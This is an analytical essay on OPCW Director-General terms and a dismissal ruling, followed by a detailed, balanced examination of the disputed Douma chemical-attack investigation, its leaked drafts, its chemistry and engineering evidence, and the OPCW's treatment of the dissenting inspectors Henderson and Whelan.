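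The OPCW still uses these terms. Its *Appointment of the Director-General* (2017) authorised the Conference's chair to sign a contract with Fernando Arias of Spain on the 2002 terms, and its *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2021) did the same for his second term. In November 2025 the Conference chose Sabrina Dallafior, a career diplomat who was then Swiss ambassador to Finland, to succeed him. Under the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), her term runs from 25 July 2026 to 24 July 2030, again on the 2002 terms, "as periodically adjusted" by the Council.

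The Council may adjust the terms only in consultation with the Director-General, and only to keep them in line with those of other heads in the UN system or of OPCW staff. The adjustment on its agenda in September 2003 concerned the Director-General's salary. A removal clause would be a much larger change, although the Council could argue for one if such clauses became usual among UN agencies, whose rules on dismissal vary.

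| Director-General | In office | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| José Bustani | May 1997 to April 2002 | Dismissed in second term |
| Rogelio Pfirter | July 2002 to July 2010 | Completed two terms |
| Ahmet Üzümcü | July 2010 to July 2018 | Completed two terms |
| Fernando Arias | July 2018 to July 2026 | Completed two terms |
| Sabrina Dallafior | Since July 2026 | First term ends July 2030 |

No Director-General since Bustani has left early. The judgment may have contributed, but so may the embarrassment of 2002 or the lack of a similar quarrel with a government that could assemble the votes. Arias did give some members cause for annoyance. *OPCW Names New Director-General* (Kimball, 2026) notes that under him the OPCW investigated chemical attacks by the former Syrian government and the illegal use of riot-control agents in the war in Ukraine. Dallafior has said that investigating all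 credible allegations is "non-negotiable".

If governments wanted to remove her, the voting rules would be the same as in 2002, but the judgment would give her a strong claim for compensation afterwards. To dismiss her lawfully, the members would need to show at least something like grave misconduct and have an impartial body hear her defence. The ordinary Appeals Council could not be that body, for the reasons the judges gave in Bustani's case.

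### Later cases before the tribunal

In February 2026 the tribunal ruled on the dismissal of two deputies to the head of another organisation, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Kanth (2026) gives the background in *Trade*, a report for the Third World Network. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala became Director-General of the WTO in March 2021 and told the deputies she had inherited that she would not keep them. Their terms were due to run until 30 September, but she offered to pay them through June. Two of them, Yonov Frederick Agah of Nigeria and Karl Brauner of Germany, went to the tribunal after the WTO refused to pay them until September.

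The judges treated her notice as the termination of a contract. The WTO's staff regulations allow this where it is desirable for the organisation's needs, and provide for an indemnity. The judges rejected the WTO's argument that no indemnity was due because the parties had not agreed on the termination. They awarded each man the three months' salary he had asked for.

The reported reasoning does not depend on independence or on Bustani's case. The WTO had a written ground for dismissal that carried a fixed payment, and the tribunal enforced the payment. The head of the organisation, who presumably needs deputies she can work with, also made the decision to dismiss without a vote by governments. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how the judges would treat another Director-General whom the members had voted out. The tribunal has since ruled for an inspector involved in the dispute over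 the OPCW's Douma report, but he was an ordinary employee challenging management.

The WTO case also shows how slow this kind of protection can be. The deputies received notice in March 2021 and a judgment almost five years later, partly because they first went through an internal appeal, which Bustani was able to skip. If a Director-General dismissed early in a four-year term had to wait that long, a favorable judgment would come only after the term had expired.

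## What is disputed in the OPCW's report on the Douma attack?

In October 2019 José Bustani sat on a panel in Brussels that accused the OPCW, which he had once led, of suppressing evidence in its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The dispute is about whether the inspectors' conclusion is correct and whether they reached it without pressure from governments or their own managers. The conclusion could be correct even if the process was flawed.

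### The attack and the air strikes

Douma is about 10 kilometres from Damascus. Syrian government forces began besieging the surrounding district, eastern Ghouta, in April 2013, and by April 2018 Douma was the last part still held by rebels, according to the OPCW (2023). Russia, the government's ally, was negotiating a surrender with Jaysh al-Islam, the Islamist group that held the town, but the talks broke down on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, medical staff in Douma reported dozens of casualties from a chemical attack. Medical workers put the dead at more than 40, according to Inquirer's *Chemical weapons watchdog says chlorine was used in Douma attack* (2019). Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender on the morning of 8 April.

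The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government. On 14 April they fired on a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs. The OPCW had announced four days earlier that it would send inspectors, but the inspectors did not reach the first of the two buildings in Douma until 21 April.

The three governments had therefore acted before any inspector saw the site, and a finding that no chemical attack had happened would have removed their justification. A finding that one had happened would implicate Syria, which promised never to use chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and embarrass Russia, whose aircraft supported the offensive. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, later compared the mood at the time to the Cuban missile crisis, because the Russian military had warned that it would destroy the missiles and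 their launchers if its troops came under threat.

### What the Fact-Finding Mission concluded

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which establishes whether chemical weapons were used in Syria, published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon in Douma. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was "likely" chlorine gas. It was "possible" that two yellow industrial cylinders found in buildings there had released it. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard of proof for international fact-finding bodies and is lower than the standard in a criminal court.

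Syria and Russia sent long lists of objections, and the OPCW (2019) replied in writing, setting out much of the evidence. The mission had brought 129 samples to the OPCW's laboratory, and two outside laboratories analysed 44 of them. They found no trace of a nerve agent, but they found chlorinated organic chemicals, which are carbon compounds that contain chlorine. The mission considered that these compounds do not occur naturally in such places.

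The mission also interviewed 39 people, 13 of them in Damascus. Witnesses reported 43 deaths, but the inspectors never examined a body because residents had buried the dead before the mission arrived. The Secretariat considered exhuming some of the bodies and received a list of conditions from Syria, but dropped the idea because of the time that had passed. The medical evidence was the weakest part of the case, and the mission could not link the reported symptoms to any specific chemical.

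The mission hired three engineering experts from three countries, who used different methods to model steel cylinders striking concrete roofs. At one building, Location 2, a cylinder lay on a roof terrace above a hole. The experts thought it had first hit the structure above the terrace, which slowed it so much that it broke the terrace floor without falling through. At Location 4, the other cylinder had apparently gone through the roof, hit the floor and come to rest on a bed. The experts concluded that falling cylinders could have caused the damage at both places.

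The Secretariat insisted that the conclusion rested on all the evidence together, not on any single item. This is a sound way to weigh evidence, but it makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to test. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* criticises the inspectors for merging all the testimony into a single account without analysing the discrepancies, and for considering no competing explanation. The second criticism goes too far, because the mission did consider whether an explosion had made the hole at Location 2, and thought it unlikely because there were no fragments of the kind an explosion leaves. The first criticism is fair, because although the Secretariat said it had to protect witnesses, a merged account also hides whether people interviewed in Damascus told a different story from the others.

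### The power to name perpetrators

The Fact-Finding Mission had no authority to say who had carried out an attack. A joint UN-OPCW body had done that until its mandate ran out in late 2017. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the Conference of the States Parties told the Secretariat to "identify the perpetrators" in Syrian cases where the mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint body had not issued a report. The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team to do this. The team began work in June 2019, according to the Director-General in an OPCW statement (2023).

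Russia argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers and encroached on those of the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The decision cited the Conference's general duty to oversee the Convention and review compliance with it. The sponsors of Bustani's dismissal had also relied on a general clause. In both cases the Conference, where no state has a veto, interpreted its powers broadly.

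The decision also raised the stakes of the mission's work on Douma, because a finding of "likely use" would now allow another team to accuse someone. The Conference voted nine days before the mission published its interim report, while the mission's members were arguing about the text. The mission's own mandate did not change, so its final report did not say who was responsible, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted.

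### The changes to the interim report

In late 2019 WikiLeaks published drafts and emails from the investigation. They came from an inspector known publicly only as Alex, who said that most of the team thought the OPCW's two reports were scientifically poor and possibly fraudulent. The website al-bab, run by the British journalist Brian Whitaker, is openly hostile to those who deny the attack, but its *Leaked OPCW documents* identifies the changes between the drafts and the published reports paragraph by paragraph.

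The first draft, titled *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), was 116 pages long, the second 34 and the published version 26. Without annexes, they were 30, 16 and 11 pages. Alex reportedly claimed that the first draft described the incident as unconnected with chemicals. The draft actually listed that as one possible explanation of the deaths, and added that the evidence did not yet allow a conclusion.

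On 22 June 2018 a member of the team complained by email to Bob Fairweather, the Director-General's British chief of cabinet. The writer said that selective omissions had introduced "an unintended bias" into the second draft, especially about the victims' symptoms and the position of the cylinders. The writer also objected to new wording in the draft, which called it "likely" that the cylinders had released chlorine or a similar chemical, and thought the evidence for this insufficient. The draft also referred to "high levels" of chlorinated compounds, although most were present only in traces.

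Ian Henderson, a South African inspector who had worked at the sites, gave a similar account in a signed statement from January 2020. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, circulated the statement to the member states in *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General* (2020). According to Henderson, someone changed the text at the last minute, against what the team had agreed, and a colleague intercepted the new version. The chief of cabinet said that the changes had not come from the Director-General's office.

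The team then resumed work on the text, and the interim report that the OPCW (2018) published on 6 July contained neither disputed phrase. It mostly described the mission's activities and reported that laboratories had found chlorinated compounds but no nerve agents. The final report restored much of the omitted material. It described the cylinders as a "possible" source and avoided the word "high", as the email had asked. It still left out a passage explaining how gas from the roof could have spread down the stairwell, and this omission weakened the case for an attack.

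Fernando Arias, who became Director-General that July, replied to the critics that the OPCW encouraged serious internal debate so that it could consider every view. His reply reasonably describes an argument that the objectors largely won, but it does not explain who rewrote the draft or why members of the team learned of the changes by chance. These are procedural failings, and since the OPCW never published the disputed wording, they have little bearing on whether the finding is correct.

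### Trace levels and the chemistry

The dispute over quantities continued until the day before publication. In emails of 5 July 2018, Sami Barrek, the Tunisian team leader, said he had cut a remark about the concentrations of the chlorinated compounds. One investigator warned that without it, some readers would conclude too quickly that there had been a chemical attack. Another asked whether Barrek was overruling the team. He answered that most members supported him and that he could decide alone.

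The email to Fairweather had said that most of these compounds were present only in parts per billion, some as low as one or two. The Courage Foundation, a whistleblower support organisation, convened the Brussels panel, which heard from an inspector on the mission. The panel argued that such traces could come from chlorinated water or wood preservatives. The final report did not state the levels, although investigators had figures for some samples. It also omitted results for control samples, which show how much of a substance is present where no attack is suspected. Household bleach can also produce some of the same compounds. The mission had dismissed bleach because it saw no discoloration, but the panel said the inspectors had not recorded that observation.

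The Secretariat's answers in 2019 did not address these points. When Russia complained that the two laboratories had agreed on only one chlorinated compound in one of 33 environmental samples, the Secretariat replied that it treated each laboratory's findings as factual. The Investigation and Identification Team replied much more fully in 2023, with help from a chemist who had not worked on the case before.

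The team's main argument concerned phenols, compounds found in concrete, paint and fabric. Chlorine atoms attach to a phenol one at a time, and each makes the next harder to add. Bleach can add three, producing trichlorophenol. According to the team, only chlorine gas is reactive enough to add a fourth, producing tetrachlorophenol. A laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room beneath the cylinder at Location 2. Some pesticides also contain it, but always alongside more pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories did not find.

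The team also compared samples from different places and found heavily chlorinated phenols near the cylinder, lightly chlorinated ones in the street, and no reportable amount in a control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine again. Wood that had been exposed to less chlorine in 2018 could still absorb more, so trichlorophenol rose fivefold in the most exposed pieces and a hundredfold in the least exposed. The pieces from floor level had been exposed to the most chlorine in 2018, which is consistent with the gas being two and a half times heavier than air.

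On 8 April 2018, someone outside the mission collected the concrete sample that contained tetrachlorophenol. It did not reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until 24 July, although the team said it could account for the sample in between. The conclusion does not depend on that sample alone, because laboratories found the same compound in paint and a pillow cover that the inspectors themselves took from Location 4.

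These results answer the objection about trace levels fairly well, because the argument depends more on which compounds appeared and where than on their amounts. They make staging with bleach very unlikely. But someone could have carried a real chlorine cylinder into a building and opened its valve, as Syria suggested had happened at Location 4, and the chemical traces might then look much the same. Russia told the OPCW in April 2019 that it did not dispute the possible presence of chlorine on the cylinders. It objected mainly to the idea that they had fallen from the air.

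### The symptoms of the victims

According to the Brussels panel, toxicologists the mission consulted in June 2018 thought that the symptoms seen in videos and described by witnesses did not match chlorine. The final report listed consultations with toxicologists in September and October 2018, but omitted the June one and did not include any of the experts' conclusions. If the panel described the documents accurately, the mission withheld an opinion that readers needed to judge its finding. This is the most serious objection about omitted evidence.

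Russia also asked how chlorine from the cylinder at Location 2 could have killed so many people on the lower floors. The cylinder held perhaps 60 to 70 kilograms, which would have escaped through an opening about three centimetres wide into a damaged, airy room at the top of the building. The mission replied that it had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the quantity of gas, because it did not know enough about the building's layout, the movement of air or the number of people inside.

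The Investigation and Identification Team attempted that work. It commissioned two independent computer models of how the gas spread, and both showed chlorine sinking from the roof through the lower floors and out into the street. A new toxicologist reviewed anonymous accounts from 55 people, including survivors and rescuers, who described coughing, suffocation and a pungent smell of chlorine. The team concluded that the gas had killed 43 people, whom it could name.

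The team's work explains how people below the roof could have died, but it doesn't fully refute the opinion given in June 2018, because nobody independent has examined the bodies. Syria and Russia suggested that rebels had brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere. Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly chlorine attack* reported that the investigators considered and rejected this.

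### Did the cylinders fall from the air?

Henderson and two universities made their own engineering assessment of the cylinders and concluded that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The assessment appeared online in May 2019, ten weeks after the mission's final report, which did not mention it.

The Russian military's experts had reached a similar conclusion. They argued that the hole at Location 2 looked as if a 120-millimetre mortar shell had made it and that nearby roofs had similar holes. They thought the cylinders were too lightly damaged to have broken through concrete, and they took traces of the explosive TNT at Location 4 as a sign of an explosion. The Secretariat replied that the laboratories had found TNT in 20 samples from both sites, as one would expect after weeks of shelling.

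Russia's calculation of speed is weaker. It worked out from the mission's charts that the experts had assumed falls of only 45 to 180 metres, while Syrian helicopters flew above 2,000 metres for safety. Russia argued that a cylinder dropped from that height would land at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage. An object would reach that speed only if there were no air resistance. Air resistance slows a real cylinder by an amount that depends on whether it falls nose first or sideways. The mission thought the cylinder at Location 4 had landed flat.

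In response to Henderson's assessment, the OPCW first denied that he had belonged to the mission, and later described him as a liaison officer who had temporarily helped to collect information. Henderson says he deployed in Douma five times for the mission and led the sub-team on three of those deployments. The OPCW also said that his theory "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate, and that the Investigation and Identification Team would consider it.

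The argument about the mandate is weak. If someone had placed the cylinders by hand to stage an attack, that would cast doubt on the mission's own conclusion that a chemical weapon had been used, whoever was to blame. The mission had also accepted its three experts' opinion that the cylinders could have made the holes, which assumes they fell at speed. It is hard to see why the report should include one engineering study and not the other.

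The OPCW also said it had considered Henderson's assessment along with the other evidence, but the timeline he gave makes this doubtful. He wrote that Barrek refused to accept it on 26 February 2019, saying he had instructions not to. Two days later Henderson left it in the OPCW's secure archive, and the chief of cabinet ordered staff to remove it and "all traces" of its delivery. The mission published its report the next day. Henderson had shown a summary to one member of the drafting team, so the drafters may have known his conclusion, but he insisted that the mission's leaders had not been allowed to read the assessment.

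Outsiders cannot compare the two sets of calculations because the OPCW refused Russia's request to publish the three experts' studies, citing confidentiality and the experts' safety. Henderson asked for a closed meeting to compare methods with the three experts, but his managers refused. The meeting might have resolved the disagreement while revealing very little to outsiders. The panel that supported Henderson admitted that it was not competent to judge between the studies.

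### The finding of January 2023

Henderson gave the Investigation and Identification Team his summary in March 2019. The team later commissioned new work from specialists in munitions, missile trajectories and falling objects. They simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two institutions carried out drop trials with cylinders. The team also considered whether someone had placed the cylinders by hand, dropped them from neighbouring buildings or launched them from the ground.

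On 27 January 2023 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. It said the helicopter had flown from the Dumayr air base and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit.

| | Interim report, July 2018 | Final report, March 2019 | Team's report, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
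| Chemical | Chlorinated compounds found, no nerve agent | Likely chlorine gas | Chlorine gas |
| The two cylinders | Left for further work | Possible source | Source of the gas |
| Responsibility | Outside the mandate | Outside the mandate | Syrian air force |

Syria and Russia had argued that a gas attack would have been pointless for an army already winning. But people who knew about the surrender talks told the team that the attack's effect on civilians, together with the threat of more shelling, had helped persuade Jaysh al-Islam to give up. Their account gives the government a plausible motive but does not prove that anyone ordered the attack.

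Syria refused the team access to Douma. The team also could not re-examine the cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in 2018 that it was storing them securely for its own investigation, whose results it never shared, and in July 2021 it announced that the cylinders had been destroyed. When asked for evidence, Russia repeated that the team had no legal basis. Syria's foreign ministry said it "totally rejects" the report, according to Press TV's *Syria strongly rejects OPCW 'misleading report' on alleged 2018 chemical attack* (2023).

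The 2023 report makes the finding of a chlorine attack considerably stronger than it was in 2019. It adds new laboratory work and trials, so the finding no longer depends on the mission's three unpublished studies alone. The report is less useful on the question of process, because its team belonged to the same Secretariat whose managers the critics accused, and chose its own experts without naming them. A panel of outside specialists agreed on by both sides, which Henderson had proposed as a last resort, would have been a more convincing check.

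### Did outside governments press the team?

Henderson gave the most specific account of pressure. He wrote that during the last discussions about the interim report, a colleague acting as mediator told him the "first floor" wanted the team to "make it sound like we found something". The first floor was the office of the Director-General, then Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey. Henderson also wrote that on 5 July 2018, the day before publication, managers summoned the whole team to a briefing where three American officials presented findings that they said "proved" the attack.

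In January 2020, Shulgin told an informal meeting of Security Council members that a member state had been directly involved in the investigation. The Brussels panel, which had heard one inspector and seen his documents, was convinced that the OPCW had suppressed evidence to favour "a preordained conclusion". Bustani said this confirmed suspicions he already had. Because of his experience in 2002, he was alert to American pressure but also had reason to expect it.

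One leaked email supports the claim in general terms. A team member who was trying to mediate between Barrek and the others wrote on 5 July that there were "pressures and expectations from all sides", and that they faced "a political wordsmithing situation". The writer worried that both camps would misuse the report. Neither the emails that al-bab describes nor Henderson's statement contains an instruction from a government.

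The American briefing is harder to judge. The Convention forbids governments to try to influence the staff in their work, but the mission was entitled to study information from any source, and Syria and Russia also supplied some. Russia brought witnesses to the OPCW's headquarters in April 2018, and its military gave Arias a file on the case a year later. Giving evidence to inspectors is different from telling them what to conclude. Even so, a government that had bombed Syria over the attack should not have presented its conclusions to the whole team the day before a report was published. If the briefing was meant to change the text, it failed, because the report did not claim that the cylinders had released chlorine.

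In July 2018 the mission's leaders formed a "core team" to finish the investigation and, according to Henderson, left out everyone who had worked in Douma except one paramedic. Most of the team's other members had worked in a neighbouring country that the OPCW did not name. Henderson thought that managers controlled the work from then on to reach the published conclusion, but he called this a perception. He also attributed his own exclusion partly to Barrek's personal discomfort with him, which would not require a foreign government's involvement.

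Henderson wrote that when he raised his concerns inside the OPCW, one of the replies was that they "would play into the Russian narrative". If a manager did say this, officials were weighing how governments would use a technical finding before deciding whether to examine it. An official who suppresses a finding to avoid helping one government has failed in the duty of independence, even if no other government asked for this. This part of the case against the OPCW is fairly strong, although it rests mainly on Henderson's word.

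Russia proposed that all the experts brief the Executive Council together. The Americans compared the idea to a Stalinist trial, and the Council voted it down. The American objection was reasonable, since inspectors could be intimidated by being questioned in front of the governments they investigate. But it does not apply to the closed scientific meeting that Henderson wanted.

### What has emerged since Assad fell

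The pressure on witnesses inside Syria has received less attention than the pressure on inspectors. The Investigation and Identification Team reported in 2023 that it had reliable indications from different sources that people who knew about the attack, including doctors, nurses and rescuers, had been threatened and coerced. It did not identify who was responsible for this pressure or use it as evidence of who had carried out the attack.

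Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syrian medics have described being pressed to give false testimony about chemical weapons, according to a headline in Actualno (2026), a Bulgarian news site. The headline does not identify the attack or who pressed them. If the medics worked in Douma and officials of the old government pressed them, their accounts would undermine the testimony on which Russia relied most. In 2020 Maxim Grigoriev, who heads a Russian foundation, presented statements from 15 witnesses from the Douma hospital and hundreds of residents as proof that no chemical attack had occurred. He had gathered the statements after the government took control of the town. False testimony would also be a reason to reread the mission's merged summary of its 39 interviews, 13 of which took place in Damascus under the old government.

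In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, as Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) reported. The decision concerned the new government's standing in the organisation and did not reopen the Douma investigation or confirm its result. A new inquiry could ask the new authorities for what Assad's government refused, including access to the buildings and to the records of that government's own investigation. Investigators could interview the hospital staff again and perhaps identify the buried dead. They could not settle the engineering dispute by measuring the cylinders again, unless Syria falsely announced in 2021 that the cylinders had been destroyed.

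## How did the OPCW treat the inspectors who disputed the Douma report?

On about 13 May 2019, Ian Henderson's engineering assessment of the two cylinders appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which argued that rebels had staged the Douma attack. Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about to end, and escorted him out of its headquarters, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). Director-General Fernando Arias ordered an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality. The inquiry also covered Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist who had left the OPCW in August 2018. Whelan spoke to the Brussels panel as "Alex" and was the main author of the first draft of the interim report.

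### The confidentiality inquiry

The inquiry ran from July 2019 to February 2020. Arias put his deputy in charge and appointed investigators from outside the OPCW, who interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), published on 6 February, gives their findings and refers to Henderson as Inspector A and Whelan as Inspector B. Both men had joined the organisation in its first years, risen to team leader, left, and returned at a lower grade.

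The investigation found that in July 2018 Henderson contacted companies about a study of the cylinders without permission, and that the Fact-Finding Mission's team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he recruited university professors, telling them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. A month later he obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's order. Henderson promised to give the university only open-source material, but the USB drive he gave the professors contained documents and images classified "Highly Protected", the highest of the OPCW's three secrecy classes. The investigation also found that he showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

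The contents of the drive are the strongest evidence against Henderson, because they do not depend on anyone's memory. If the findings are accurate, he broke the rules whether or not his engineering analysis was right. The investigators were less convincing when they called his part in the mission "minor". They relied on the fact that the mission's mandates did not name him, but they also found that he had taken measurements, helped to process the cylinders and later made an inventory of the secret information about them. He was therefore well placed to judge the cylinders, though not the later evidence.

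The case against Whelan was weaker. He had stayed at the command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for work in the field. The investigators found that after he left the OPCW, he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information, which some of them had no need to know. He also knew about Henderson's assessment before it appeared online. The investigators found an "insufficient evidential basis" to conclude that either man had sent it to the website, so they never identified the source of the leak that had prompted the inquiry. They still called both men's breaches "deliberate and premeditated".

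The investigators also cited a letter from Whelan to Arias as evidence that Whelan wanted to keep influencing the investigation. Writing to the head of an organisation is an ordinary way to object to its work. *Highly Protected* (Maté, 2026) reports that the OPCW later complained that Whelan's two letters to Arias, from March and April 2019, contained secret details from toxicologists. Arias was entitled to know those details, so the fault can only have been in how Whelan obtained, kept or sent them. Maté writes for The Grayzone, a website that has campaigned for the two inspectors for years.

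The inquiry examined how the men handled information and did not assess their scientific claims. The investigators pointed out that the mission had done most of its analysis in its last seven months, after both men had lost access to the evidence. This is a good reason for caution about their views on the final conclusion. But Whelan had attended the June 2018 consultation with toxicologists, so it does not answer his main complaint, that the final report left that consultation out. The investigators also noted that Whelan had agreed in writing to the published interim report, but this did not commit him to a final report that came out six months after he left.

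The OPCW had good reason to protect its files. Its witnesses and experts relied on anonymity, and in April 2018 four Russian intelligence agents were caught trying to break into its wireless network from a neighbouring car park. Al-bab suggests that Russia had seen Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, because a Russian letter of 26 April 2019 made similar points about the cylinders. The letter is weak evidence, since Russia's own military experts had studied the cylinders and could have reached the same conclusions themselves.

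After the inquiry, the OPCW promised more confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its secrecy rules. For the review, it compared its rules with those of six other organisations. None of these measures gave an inspector a way to record a scientific disagreement and have someone independent consider it.

### Were the inspectors whistleblowers?

Arias told the member states that the two men "are not whistleblowers". He said they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry could not support this description of the conclusions, because the investigators had not tested them. Being wrong also does not normally disqualify someone as a whistleblower, since the usual test is whether the person had reasonable grounds to believe that something improper had happened.

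Whelan (2026) gives a different account of his motives. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 because he suspected that Arias, who became Director-General only after the interim report came out, did not know how managers had tried to change its first draft. He says he was objecting to "the impropriety and scientific bias" of the inquiry, not disputing whether a chemical attack had taken place. In April he offered to fly to the Netherlands for a meeting. The chief of cabinet replied that Whelan could write again and that a meeting might be possible, depending on what he wrote.

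Whelan thought the chief of cabinet had a conflict of interest because he had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the air strikes on Syria over the attack. Whelan offers no evidence that the chief of cabinet acted for France, but Arias could have avoided the doubt by giving the complaint to someone whose former government had not taken part in the strikes. Arias replied to Whelan on 7 June. By Whelan's account, the reply addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

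In August 2019 Whelan emailed two colleagues who had gone with him to Germany to consult the toxicologists. He wrote that they had a "professional and moral obligation" to make sure Arias understood how serious the matter was. The colleagues forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who replied, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". The same day, the OPCW notified Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak. Six months later Arias sanctioned him and barred him for life from working there.

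The instruction is less damning than Whelan suggests, because the inquiry was already open and managers may reasonably tell staff not to discuss a case with someone under investigation. But Whelan first wrote in March, four months before the inquiry began, and nobody discussed the substance of his complaint with him in those months either.

Confidentiality did not always protect the inspectors. According to the Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation*, someone leaked a draft reply from Arias to Whelan in November 2020. The investigative website Bellingcat published it with Whelan's name as if Arias had sent it, although he never had. If the draft was genuine, someone with access to the Director-General's correspondence had also broken the confidentiality rules, this time to a critic's disadvantage. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part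 1* had already called Whelan's claims about the chemistry "flawed and hugely overstated" in January 2020.

The Grayzone also obtained an email in which a third former official, who had held a senior post, attributed their silence to outside pressure and possible threats to their family, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*. The official is anonymous and nobody independent appears to have verified the email, so it can support only the view that some staff were afraid.

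### Bustani's support and the Security Council

José Bustani continued to support the inspectors after the Brussels panel. He is a director of the Berlin Group 21, which campaigns for the OPCW to answer the inspectors' complaints. Its other directors include Hans von Sponeck, a former UN Assistant Secretary-General, and Richard Falk, a former UN special rapporteur. In March 2021 supporters sent a "Statement of Concern" to Arias and copied it to the delegations of all 193 member states, according to the Courage Foundation's *Leading International Voices and Chemical Weapons Experts Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2021).

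The signatories included four former OPCW team leaders, whose opinion carries professional weight. The 28 also included the film director Oliver Stone and the musician Roger Waters, as al-bab (2021) noted in an article that dwelt on the campaigners' other causes. Falk, for instance, had accused the US authorities of an apparent cover-up over the attacks of 11 September 2001. That may affect how far to trust his judgment, but it has no bearing on whether the OPCW left a toxicological opinion out of its report.

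In October 2020 the UN Security Council refused to hear Bustani on the Douma dispute. The refusal did not breach any rule on the independence of officials, because the Council may choose whom it hears. Bustani had left the OPCW 16 years before the attack and had no first-hand knowledge of the investigation, but he could have told the Council from experience how a government can put pressure on the organisation. By refusing to hear him, the Council avoided a public exchange with the one former Director-General who supported the inspectors.

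### The tribunal's ruling for Whelan

Whelan challenged his sanction before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003. Transcend's *Highly Protected* (2026), a reprint of Maté's article, links to the ruling, Judgment No. 5122, in the tribunal's database. The judges issued it in about November 2025, since al-bab described it as six months old in May 2026. It attracted little notice until Maté published an article by Whelan about it on 30 April 2026.

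According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, which takes the side of Whelan's supporters, the judges found that the OPCW had punished Whelan without properly informing him of the charges or giving him due process. They set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and ordered it to pay €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. Al-bab, which is hostile to Whelan, also reports that the decision rested on due process, and adds that he had first sought €350,000.

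This resembles the reasoning in Bustani's case, in which the judges found the accusation too vague to answer. It also makes Whelan's conduct during the inquiry look more reasonable, since someone who does not know exactly what he is accused of has good reason to ask. The investigators recorded that he had refused to cooperate and had set conditions that the OPCW's procedures did not allow. According to al-bab, he had replied to their invitation with questions and demands about the inquiry's procedure and scope.

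Whelan says that Arias punished him for supposedly contributing to the leak, but the published report did not find enough evidence that he had sent the assessment to the website. If both are accurate, the OPCW either punished him for something its investigators could not establish or did not make clear why it punished him.

### What the ruling proves

Whelan and Maté claim much more than a procedural victory. Whelan argues that the case forced the OPCW to confirm that it withheld critical evidence, that it made spurious accusations against dissenting inspectors, and that its managers refused to engage with them.

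The first claim relies on a passage in the OPCW's written defence, where it complained that Whelan's letters contained information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report". This is an admission that the mission consulted toxicologists and left out what they told it, which settles the factual part of the dispute. Maté treats it as an admission of censorship, but the OPCW gives no reason for the omission in the passage he quotes, and the passage is one party's statement, not a finding by the judges. Secrecy alone does not explain the omission well, because the final report mentioned later consultations with toxicologists, and the mission could have summarised the earlier opinion without naming the experts.

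According to Maté, the German military toxicologists thought that rapid foaming at the mouth and the victims' collapse without trying to escape did not fit chlorine exposure. Bellingcat replied in 2020 that this reported conclusion was inconsistent with the known effects of inhaling chlorine. The judges did not choose between these opinions.

The second claim goes beyond the ruling. A tribunal can set aside a punishment because the procedure was unfair without deciding that the accusation was false. The published accounts do not show that the judges found Whelan had followed the rules.

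The ruling does not endorse the inquiry report's conclusions, although al-bab treats it as if it did. Al-bab states that the judges appear to have called for the report to be withdrawn, though not because anything was wrong with its conclusions. But if the OPCW did not properly tell Whelan the charges, he had no fair chance to answer them, and the findings against him are untested. The report was still on the OPCW's website when al-bab published its article. The case concerned only Whelan, so it did not clear Henderson, against whom the evidence was stronger.

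The third claim has the best support, from the chief of cabinet's email and from a contradiction in the OPCW's account of when Whelan left the investigation. In July 2018 governments sent the team leader questions about the interim report. The OPCW told the tribunal that Whelan came to the mission's offices every day to demand access to the questions and answers, but had no right to them because he had handed over his material on 12 July. Whelan says he asked once. He also quotes a June 2019 letter in which Arias wrote that Whelan remained on the team until he completed the handover by 3 August. By Arias's dates, Whelan was still on the team when the team leader excluded him from discussion of the interim report, of which he was the main author. That shows poor treatment of a colleague, but not that the mission's conclusion was wrong or that a government was behind it.

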